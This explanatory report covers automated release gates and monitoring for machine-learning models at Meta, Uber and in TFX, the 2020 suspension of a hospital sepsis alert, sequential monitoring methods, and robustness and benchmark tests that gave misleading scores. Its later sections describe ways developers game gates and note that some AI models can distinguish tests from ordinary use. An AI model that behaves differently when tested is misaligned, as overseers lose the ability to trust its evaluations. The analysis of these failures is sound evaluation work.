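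Automatic decisions are the norm at Meta. *Conveyor* (2023), a later paper on the deployment tool, covers more than 30,000 release pipelines. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers (standard packages of software), 97% release new versions without manual intervention, and 55% release every code change as soon as it passes automated tests. For these services, a person normally steps in only after a check has failed.

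### Meta's results

KL and colleagues say that the system prevents a "significant number" of incidents a year, but don't give the number. Their main figure is the false positive rate across the company, which fell from 12.1% to 2.7% over one year. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the automatic count understated the rate by only 0.5%.

The paper doesn't define the rate. If it is the share of failures that were false alarms, only about one failure in 37 was false by the end of the year. If it is the share of sound releases that a check stopped, the result is much less impressive. Facebook said in 2021 that its tool could handle more than 100,000 deployments a week, and stopping 2.7% of 100,000 sound releases would mean 2,700 needless stops. The first reading is more likely because the two engineers examined only failures. For the same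 reason, their review could not find bad releases that passed every check.

Microsoft has published fuller results for a comparable system, Gandalf (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). For one class of cloud software updates, Gandalf reported 39 incidents, two of them false alarms. Its precision (the share of alarms that were real) was 94.9%, and its recall (the share of real problems that raised an alarm) was 99.8%. On another class of updates, it caught 155 critical failures in eight months with 92.4% precision and missed no high-impact incidents. These figures show that an automatic release check can be accurate when the faults are crashes and errors, which are much easier to recognise than a model's bad predictions.

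To identify and reduce false alarms, Meta uses software that compares its checks' verdicts every day with what happened next, including whether engineers retried the same change after a rollback. Retries are useful but imperfect evidence, since a team that habitually retries everything may make real failures look like false alarms. Owners then see a false alarm rate for each of their checks. They can also test a proposed threshold on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught and what it would have stopped by mistake. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did.

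Meta is also testing whether software can choose the thresholds. A pilot on about 5% of services uses a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the probability that a deployment will fail. Its inputs include the check's recent history, how much the measurement normally varies, the size of the deployment and the type of service. In early results, the recommended thresholds were 30% less tight with no loss of recall, which suggests that many existing thresholds are stricter than necessary. Service owners don't yet receive these recommendations. The finding depends on knowing which past releases were bad, so unnoticed faults could make looser thresholds look safer than they are.

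### Uber's controls for models

Uber applies similar methods specifically to machine learning. Its central platform, Michelangelo, supports more than 400 uses of machine learning and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak. In 2025, Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* described the safeguards the company introduced in the first half of that year.

A new model first makes predictions on historical data. Models that serve live requests then go through shadow testing, in which the new model receives the same live inputs as the current one and the system records its predictions without using them. Next, the new model handles a small share of real traffic. If errors, response time or processor use exceed their limits, the system automatically returns to the last version known to work.

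Shadow testing covered over 75% of Uber's critical online uses, and the company planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. The coverage figure doesn't show how thorough the tests were. The automatic version looks mainly for prediction drift, a change in the pattern of the model's answers. Teams that want their own pass conditions have to set up a more flexible version. Uber also gives full credit to teams that instead run their own experiments, such as measuring how many customers complete a purchase.

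None of the three triggers that Uber names for automatic rollback measures whether predictions are right, so a model that returns bad estimates quickly and without error messages would not set them off. Uber has separate monitoring for predictions and inputs, which raises alerts and, in high-risk cases, can block a model from moving to the next stage until someone has fixed the problem.

The choice of triggers is understandable because the correct answers needed to measure accuracy can arrive late. One machine learning engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) said that feedback always arrived at least two weeks late. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) had already identified this as the obstacle to automatic rollback, which needs a measure of quality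 that most deployments lack. It proposed training a second model to estimate the first one's accuracy on live data without correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, found that teams commonly use drift as a substitute for accuracy. Drift is a weak substitute because, as Arnold and colleagues point out, inputs can change without making the model less accurate, so drift alarms are often false.

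Automatic blocking and rollback are harder with language models. In the talk *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, Microsoft engineer Burns (2025) observes that it is rarely clear whether a new release works or is broken. A new version improves some answers and worsens others, and a rule that checks for crashes will detect neither change.

Uber also scores each family of models on whether its team has evaluated it in the last 30 days, tested it in shadow, written tests for its code and set up monitoring. By mid-2025, more than 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. The score measures whether safeguards are in place, not what they find, so it can't show that the models are sound. Uber published no count of rollbacks, false alarms or overrides, but it said that faults which used to go unnoticed for days were now detected within hours.

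### The blessing step in TensorFlow Extended

TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's toolkit for building machine learning pipelines, has a gate that checks the quality of a model's predictions. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a component, the Evaluator, that runs the new model and a baseline, such as the model now in service, on the same labelled data. If the new model meets the developer's thresholds, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed". TensorFlow states that the Pusher, the component that sends models to the servers, will not push a model without a blessing. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* recommends also checking that the model can run on the production system. The gate works only if the developer connects these parts, because both approvals are optional inputs to the Pusher.

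In TensorFlow's example, the new model must be right at least half the time and no less accurate than the baseline, both on the whole dataset and on each slice (trips that start at a given hour). The first run has no baseline, so only the fixed minimum applies. In a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, random guessing would get half the answers right.

The baseline can also slip over time. Suppose a developer allows each new model to be half a percentage point less accurate than the last blessed one. After ten releases, accuracy could have fallen by five points even though every model was blessed. A realistic fixed minimum for accuracy prevents this.

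### Which of these controls test robustness

| Control | What it measures | What it can stop | Tests robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's health checks | Errors, crashes, delays, processor and memory use | A release in progress | No |
| Uber's automatic rollback | Errors, delays, processor use | A release in progress | No |
| Uber's shadow tests and drift checks | Changes in live inputs and predictions | Promotion of a model, in high-risk cases | Partly |
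| TFX blessing | Accuracy and similar measures, overall and by slice | A new model before release | Only if the developer adds suitable data |

None of these controls perturbs or attacks a model's inputs by default. Uber's shadow tests come closest to a robustness test because they expose the model to any distribution shift in the live data. But the automatic version measures how much the predictions have changed, not how much performance has dropped, as a robustness test would.

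A TFX user could build a robustness gate with little extra tooling. They would add blurred or corrupted copies of the evaluation examples, mark them in a separate column and define them as a slice. The Evaluator would then not bless a model that did badly on that slice. Some teams already test for robustness by hand. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a closed environment where staff pretended to be abusive customers to see whether a chatbot would swear back. Staff then used the results to write filters for its replies.

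### Noisy checks, loosened thresholds and missing owners

KL and colleagues regard false alarms as the main burden of running health checks. Some of Meta's thresholds were so tight that ordinary variation exceeded them, and some checks failed because of faults in services that the team didn't control. Each false alarm held up a release and the others queued behind it. When most alarms were false, engineers stopped investigating them, and some filed paperwork to delete the check.

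The interviews by Shankar and colleagues suggest that this is common elsewhere. One engineer said that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that staff typically ignored most of them. At another company, new recruits panicked in their first two turns on duty, so the company had them follow an experienced colleague until they could recognise the patterns. That company was also building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often staff had acted on similar ones. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the study, includes the engineer's example of an alert that had appeared about 1,000 times and been ignored 45% of the time. Such a filter reduces unnecessary alerts, but it may also hide a real warning that staff have been wrongly ignoring.

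This evidence is mostly about alerts, which people can ignore without immediate consequences. A gate holds up their work, so frequent false alarms give them a stronger reason to bypass it. Facebook included an option to skip unreliable checks, which shows that it expected people to want one, but there are no published figures on how often a skipped check turned out to be right.

Loosening the threshold can do the same damage as skipping the check. Suppose a check stops any release that raises the error rate by more than 5%. It wrongly stops releases with measured increases of 6%, 8% and 11%, and each time the owner raises the limit just enough to let the release through. A later release that actually raises errors by 10% will then pass. Each adjustment seemed reasonable because the owner could see the false alarm but not the future miss. KL and colleagues warn against tuning only for noise,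 since a check loose enough never to fail catches nothing.

Testing a proposed threshold on past data lets the owner see the trade-off before committing to the threshold. But Meta's 30 days of history may contain few serious failures. If a check guards against something that happens once a year, loosening it will usually appear harmless.

Thresholds also go out of date when nobody adjusts them. A service changes daily, but its check stays the same and its owner moves on to other work. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that no one knows how to set the limits. Several others said that after the person who wrote a check left, their successors struggled to work out what its limits meant. Some teams bought monitoring services to avoid the problem, but couldn't interpret the statistics or act on them. Meta's long-term aim is for checks to tune themselves, with owners needed only when a service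 starts or changes fundamentally. That would keep thresholds current, but it would leave fewer people able to judge whether a failed check is correct.

### When the old version is no better

Automatic rollback assumes that the previous version still works. This is usually a fair assumption for ordinary software, since that version was in service a few minutes earlier, but machine learning models go out of date even if nobody changes them. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, so the last good version is normally recent. But if a gate rejects every retrained model for two months, even correctly, the model in service is two months old.

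The previous model may also be unable to use the current data. Uber says that many severe incidents begin with changes to the data a model receives, such as unexpected missing values or a new format. Restoring the old model doesn't repair the data, and it can make matters worse if engineers had adapted only the new version to the new format. A rule triggered only by a rise in errors can't distinguish faulty data from a faulty model, so the pipeline built by Sadeghian and colleagues checks for corrupt inputs as well as poor accuracy.

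There may be no old model ready to restore. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes servers that took longer to start because they had to load many old models that no longer received traffic. Uber solved this by retiring such models automatically. This is sensible, but a team that relies on one of them as a fallback has to exempt it.

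Several engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model in reserve. One said it was important to have some model running, even if the company had to "cut the losses". Shankar and colleagues note in the 2022 version of their study that switching to the fallback after a false alarm can reduce accuracy. A team can measure that reduction beforehand by running the fallback in shadow on current traffic, as Uber does with new models.

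Engineers may also be able to avoid going back to an old version. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes how the company put many new features behind a switch, separate from the release of the code. If a feature caused trouble, engineers turned it off and left the rest of the current version running. The same approach works for a model that adds something optional, such as a suggested reply, but not for one the product needs, such as a model that sets every price or approves every payment.

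## A hospital sepsis alert switched off in 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital suspended a model that nobody had changed, whereas Meta and Uber mostly use their controls to catch faults in new versions. The model warned staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. When the first COVID-19 patients arrived, the warnings multiplied, nurses complained, and the hospital turned them off. The published accounts don't mention a robustness test or an automatic trigger.

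### What staff saw and who decided

Epic Systems supplies the Epic Sepsis Model with its patient records software. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

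Nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, say the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, say the committee governing clinical AI decided to do so. They attribute the problem to distribution shift, since the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh co-wrote both papers, so neither is an independent account.

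Alerts also rose outside Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, or 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%.

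Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone can't explain the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the alert rate would have risen to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, from COVID-19 symptoms that resembled sepsis, or from both. The study can't separate these causes because it didn't measure whether the alerts were correct.

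Neither paper describes a replacement for the alert. Presumably the nurses and doctors, who had treated sepsis without the model until recently, fell back on their own judgement.

The hospital later turned the alerts back on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version at Michigan and three other health systems. All four had used the original for live alerts until they switched, and Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. Michigan must therefore have restored the original at some point in the four and a half years after the shutdown, but none of these papers gives the date or the conditions. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model, which suggests a more permanent shutdown than the one that took place.

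### Weak before the pandemic

The model had serious problems before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. It excluded patients whose care teams could receive the alerts, because an alert might have changed the treatment and so the result.

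Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 843 (12%) of the about 6,900 flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. Part of the gap may be because the researchers defined sepsis by official diagnostic criteria, whereas Epic had relied on records of treatment.

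A later Michigan study found a worse problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts the model's performance at 87% without that restriction and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful as an early warning. The study's data run to December 2020, so the pandemic may account for some of the result.

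The poor results from 2018 and 2019 came before the pandemic, so it can't have caused them. The weaknesses they revealed don't explain the jump in alerts, because the model already had them in the winter of 2019–20, when the alert rate was steady at about 9%. It is unknown how much accuracy fell during the surge, if it fell at all. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but they published no accuracy figures for April 2020.

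The suspension may have been right even if the model's accuracy did not drop. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so a correct warning about a patient with a viral disease could still prompt the wrong response. The hospital also gave up little by suspending the alert, because it found only a third of sepsis cases and doctors would have noticed some of those anyway.

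Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits and found that the second version outperformed the original at every site, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of flagged visits at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a single national threshold would suit few hospitals. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

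Whether the model passes can depend on how it is scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. A gate requiring an AUC of at least 0.75 would pass the model under the first method and block it under the second.

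### Would an automatic trigger have done better?

The counts from the 24 hospitals give a rough idea of when a fixed rule would have stopped the alerts. A rule that stops them when the share of patients setting them off is 50% above its pre-pandemic level would have done so at the end of the third week after the first COVID-19 case, when the share reached 15%. Michigan acted during the fourth week, so the rule would have stopped the alerts at most a week earlier. The total number of alerts did not reach the same 50% margin until the end of the fifth week, after the nurses had got the alerts paused. Michigan's own figures may have differed from the pooled ones, but the choice between two reasonable measures affects the timing more here than the choice between a rule and a committee.

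Either rule could also switch off a sound model in the week that staff need it most, because both limit the volume of alerts, which should increase when patients are sicker.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes the same difficulty in retail. A shop sees from its monitoring that younger customers are visiting its website less. The cause might be a rival's sale, a fault in the data feed, or a harmless advertising campaign for older customers, and the statistic looks the same in each case. The staff at Michigan knew there was a pandemic, but they could not have learned that from statistics on the model's inputs.

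A trigger based on accuracy would measure the right thing, but it requires data on which patients had sepsis. It would also need a fixed minimum, as a TFX gate does, because a trigger that only detects decline would not catch a model that missed 67% of cases in both 2019 and 2020. The hospital should check that the model meets that minimum on its own patients before anyone relies on the alerts.

On this evidence, the most useful automatic control would have been an alarm that convened the committee when alert volume jumped. It might have prevented a few days of overload while leaving the committee to decide whether to switch off the model, since alert volume can jump either because more patients are sick or because the model is failing.

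### Looking every week

Frequent monitoring creates a statistical problem whatever the monitor measures. Suppose a hospital tests a sound model every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weeks are independent, the chance of getting through a year without one is

0.95⁵² = 0.07

So 93% of sound models set off at least one false alarm a year. An organisation that has 1,000 sound models and suspends any model that fails a single test would wrongly suspend about 930 of them a year.

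An analyst can keep the yearly rate below 5% by dividing the 5% among the 52 tests, as ease.ml/ci can divide its failure probability among versions, but the protection ends after a year. To make it last indefinitely, the analyst could allow 2.5% in the first week, 1.25% in the second, and keep halving the allowance each week. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the tenth week the allowance is 0.005% and the test can detect very little.

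Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's separately, doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated 1,000 data streams whose distribution never changed. They repeated a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate as each stream grew to 1,000 points. The share of streams with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

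A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over all the looks together, however many there are. One way to build such a test is to bet against the model. Suppose a model is acceptable if it errs on no more than 10% of cases. An analyst starts with £1 of imaginary money and, after each case, multiplies it by 2.8 if the model was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

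0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The bet is fair, and at lower error rates it loses money on average. Either way, the chance of *ever* turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore check the balance after every case, for years, and raise the alarm if it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The balance grows faster as the model gets worse. At an error rate of 20%, it usually takes somewhat more than 100 cases to reach £20, and at 30% it takes a little over 20. With these fixed stakes, the balance tends to shrink at any error rate below about 18%, so the test would probably miss a rise from 10% to 15%. Practical methods adjust the stakes as evidence accumulates.

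### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas use sequential tests to ask whether the model's risk, meaning its average error or other loss, has risen by more than a set tolerance. A change in the patients that leaves performance roughly where it was should not set off the alarm. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the model's risk on labelled data from normal conditions, and add a margin for chance to get an upper limit, U.
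2. As labelled cases arrive from live use, calculate a lower limit, L, on the live risk. L has to hold at every look simultaneously.
3. Raise the alarm if L > U + tolerance.

The analyst divides the permitted false alarm rate between the two limits, for example 2.5% each. The method makes no assumption about how the data have changed, but it needs a loss with a fixed maximum and assumes that cases are independent.

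Because of the two margins, the error rate can rise by more than the tolerance without setting off the alarm. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 1,000 validation cases, the margin is 2.5 points (about what Podkopaev and Ramdas found with 1,000 cases in one simulation), and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then sounds only if L exceeds 17.5%. If the true error rate rises to 16%, the model has worsened by more than the tolerance, but the alarm will probably never sound. A larger validation set would bring the threshold closer to 15%.

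They tested the method on pictures with artificial faults. In one experiment, a small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was given blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones in batches of 50. The tolerance was a rise of 10 points in the error rate. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digit sideways was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and a change counted as harmful if the set contained the right label at least five percentage points less often. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images could have raised the alarm in all of these cases.

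The experiments used sudden, artificial changes and supplied the correct answers immediately, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Slow or late changes are harder to detect because, when conditions keep changing, the method tracks average risk since launch. If a model errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and 30% of later ones, its average error rate takes about another 3,333 cases to pass 15%, even before any allowance for chance.

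Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an analyst can instead start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any test fires. This catches late changes sooner but gives up the lifetime guarantee on false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% false alarm rate, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this approach and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

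### When the correct answers are late or missing

All of this depends on learning which predictions were wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use outcomes that arrive late, but its alarm is then late too. If Michigan had needed four weeks to confirm each case of sepsis, the test would have had no confirmed sepsis outcomes for COVID-19 patients when the committee acted.

A partial answer is to confirm a few cases quickly and estimate the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply provisional labels for the unconfirmed cases, then correct for that model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

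error rate = provisional error rate on unconfirmed cases + (true error rate − provisional error rate, both on confirmed cases)

Suppose the error rate on 1,000 unconfirmed cases is 12% when measured with provisional labels. On 100 confirmed cases, the provisional labels give an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 18%. Adding this difference of seven percentage points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 19%.

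The correction works on average, and the limit on false alarms holds, however bad the second model is. A bad second model makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues adjust its weight using only earlier data. They report faster and more accurate detection than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task.

Their method still needs true labels for a random sample of cases in every period. A hospital that confirms only the patients whose doctors ordered a blood culture doesn't have such a sample, because it leaves out the patients everyone overlooked. The correction would carry that bias into the estimate. Paying reviewers to examine 100 randomly chosen records each week would be slower and more expensive, but it would support the guarantee.

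Other recent methods use no true labels. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how reliable the model's own probabilities are or how often the labelling model errs. A pandemic could make those assumptions false.

### When treatment changes the answer

A useful medical alert can look like a false alarm in the record if staff respond to it and prevent the crisis it predicted.

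Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would suffer a crisis without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 100. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 60 crises.

| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have a crisis | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who have a crisis | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
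| Share of alerts that look correct | 30% | 15% |
| Share of crises the model flagged | 60% | 43% |

The model is just as good as before, but a trigger with a 10-point tolerance would suspend it. Better treatment would make the recorded figures even worse.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found the same effect in simulations. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value. The paper proposes estimating how many crises the alerts prevented and adding them back to the counts. In the example, adding back the 30 prevented crises means that 60 of the 200 alerts are correct and 60 of the 100 crises are flagged, as before.

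The estimate has to be based on knowledge of how well the treatment works, including for the kind of patient who now receives it. If doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that the records don't capture, the correction will be wrong, and no test on the records can reveal the error. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while the Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

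A hospital could get cleaner data by withholding alerts from a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically doubtful once staff rely on the alerts, because those patients may get worse care. The objection is weaker for a model of unproven value, and it doesn't apply before launch, when the hospital can run the model on all patients without showing staff the alerts.

With sepsis, the distortion can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Under the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help create the diagnosis that makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. Where this happens,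 a hospital's monitoring could show steady accuracy while the model gets worse.

### Fixing the criteria for an update in advance

Retraining on data from recent patients is a common remedy for distribution shift, but a retrained medical model may need a regulator's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out which changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device, how it will test them, and the acceptance criteria each new version must meet. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the FDA has agreed five guiding principles for such plans with its Canadian and British counterparts.

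The plan sets criteria that an update must meet before release, and the manufacturer can't quietly lower them after seeing the results. An update that misses them falls outside what the FDA authorised, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and the existing version normally stays in use. But at Michigan the existing version was the problem, and a rule that blocks bad updates would not have helped the committee decide whether to turn it off.

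## Robustness scores that misled: gamed and faulty tests

The acceptance criteria in an FDA change plan are only as reliable as the test that applies them. Tests that produced wrong results are well documented in research on adversarial attacks. Researchers published image-classifier defences with high robustness scores, and other researchers then retested them.

### Defences that failed a second test

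In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven owed their scores to a weakness in the test. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, using perturbations no larger than the original researchers had allowed.

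In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 newer defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and bypassed all of them.

The table shows some of the results as the share of attacked images that the model still classified correctly. Adversarial training, in the first row, means training a model on attacked images until it gets them right.

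| Defence | Re-tested | First reported | On re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image before classifying it | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest signals, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several models whose answers form an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
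| Group of models trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Averaging over blends with other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up under attack. One kept 15% accuracy, but its claimed accuracy was only 16%. The other, adversarial training on its own, kept 47%.

That 47% makes the first row of the table more worrying. Both defences were tested on the same images with the same limit on perturbation. A release gate with a pass mark of 60% would have passed the model with coarser pixel coding, whose true score was 30%, and blocked the better one. A gate that only required the new model to beat the old one would have failed in the same way. If no model can reach the pass mark on a working test, any model that passes does so because the test is faulty.

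### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change would fool the model. Nobody can try every permitted change, so the tester searches for a harmful one and counts the image as safe if the search fails. Therefore

measured accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of vulnerable images that the attack missed

The last term can't be negative, so this error can only make the model look better than it is. A bigger test set doesn't correct this, because it reduces only the error from chance.

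Tramèr and colleagues show how much the result depends on the tester's effort. The group of models in the sixth row had a reported accuracy of 48.4%. Without altering the models, the researchers lowered this to 26% by changing one setting of the same attack, then to 10% by running it for longer and to 7% by repeating it. Adding a different kind of attack eventually lowered the accuracy to zero.

The usual attack looks for small changes to an input that make the model less sure of the right answer, and keeps adding them until the model gets it wrong. Seven of the 2018 defences disrupted this search, so the attack failed and the models appeared robust, even though changes that could fool them still existed.

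Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a specific defence after studying how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many of these evaluations were too weak, often because the researchers had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

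The way a tester combines several attacks also affects the score. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a second fools it on 40 others. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, so a tester who reports the worse of the two results will report 60%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, which leaves an accuracy of only 20%. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its most successful attack.

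Adaptive evaluation is still the standard in 2026, and few defences do well under it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of researchers proposing defences that adaptive attacks then break. Adversarial training has held up, but it lowers accuracy on clean images, becomes harder with larger models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack left out of the training. Other defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof typically covers only changes so small that a person would also miss somewhat larger ones. Passing a test against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

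### How a gate rewards the error

An inflated score in a research paper mostly wastes other researchers' time. But when the score decides whether a model can be used, the team that built the model benefits from the error and has little reason to look for it. Facebook's teams could skip checks, but teams that can't may game them instead.

A developer may tune the model to the known test. The 80% score in the table came about this way, perhaps unintentionally, because the researchers trained the model against one attack and then measured its robustness with the same attack.

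A robustness test may also use conditions that favour the defence. The defence that averages over blends scored 63.4% against an attacker who didn't know about it, and much of the original paper covered this case. It scored about 57% against the researchers' own adaptive attack and 43.9% on the re-test. The same model without the defence scored 42.5%.

A third option is to narrow the declared use. A team whose model fails on night-time photographs can declare it suitable for daytime use only. This is sensible only if something then prevents night-time photographs from reaching the model, because the declaration alone doesn't reduce the risk.

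Developers can also avoid the full robustness test by splitting a change into small steps. Suppose a gate requires the test only when a new version changes more than 10% of predictions. Three successive versions that each change 4% can change up to 12% in total without triggering it. The organisation can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully tested, instead of the one just before it.

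Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency described in its notice of violation of September 2015. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to work out whether the car was in a laboratory. The emissions controls worked fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

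Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year, and admitted the deception only after regulators made clear they would not certify its next diesel models without a proper explanation. So a release gate helped end the deception, but only because somebody had already tested the cars outside the standard conditions. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use.

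### Tests that mark right answers wrong

A faulty test can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. The best recent evidence comes from capability benchmarks rather than robustness tests, but similar faults can arise in any test with an answer key.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems drawn from real open-source software. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the change works. Three engineers screened each problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not reliably solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so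 a correct repair that didn't use the name failed. In others, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed those 82 would score 83.6%, so a gate with a pass mark of 85% would block it.

The same benchmark can also pass models that should fail, because some have been exposed to the answers. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for certain problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

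OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. But Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's audit probably understates how often the test passed wrong solutions, because it covered only problems that the model had often failed. The review of failed health checks at Meta likewise could not show how many checks had wrongly passed.

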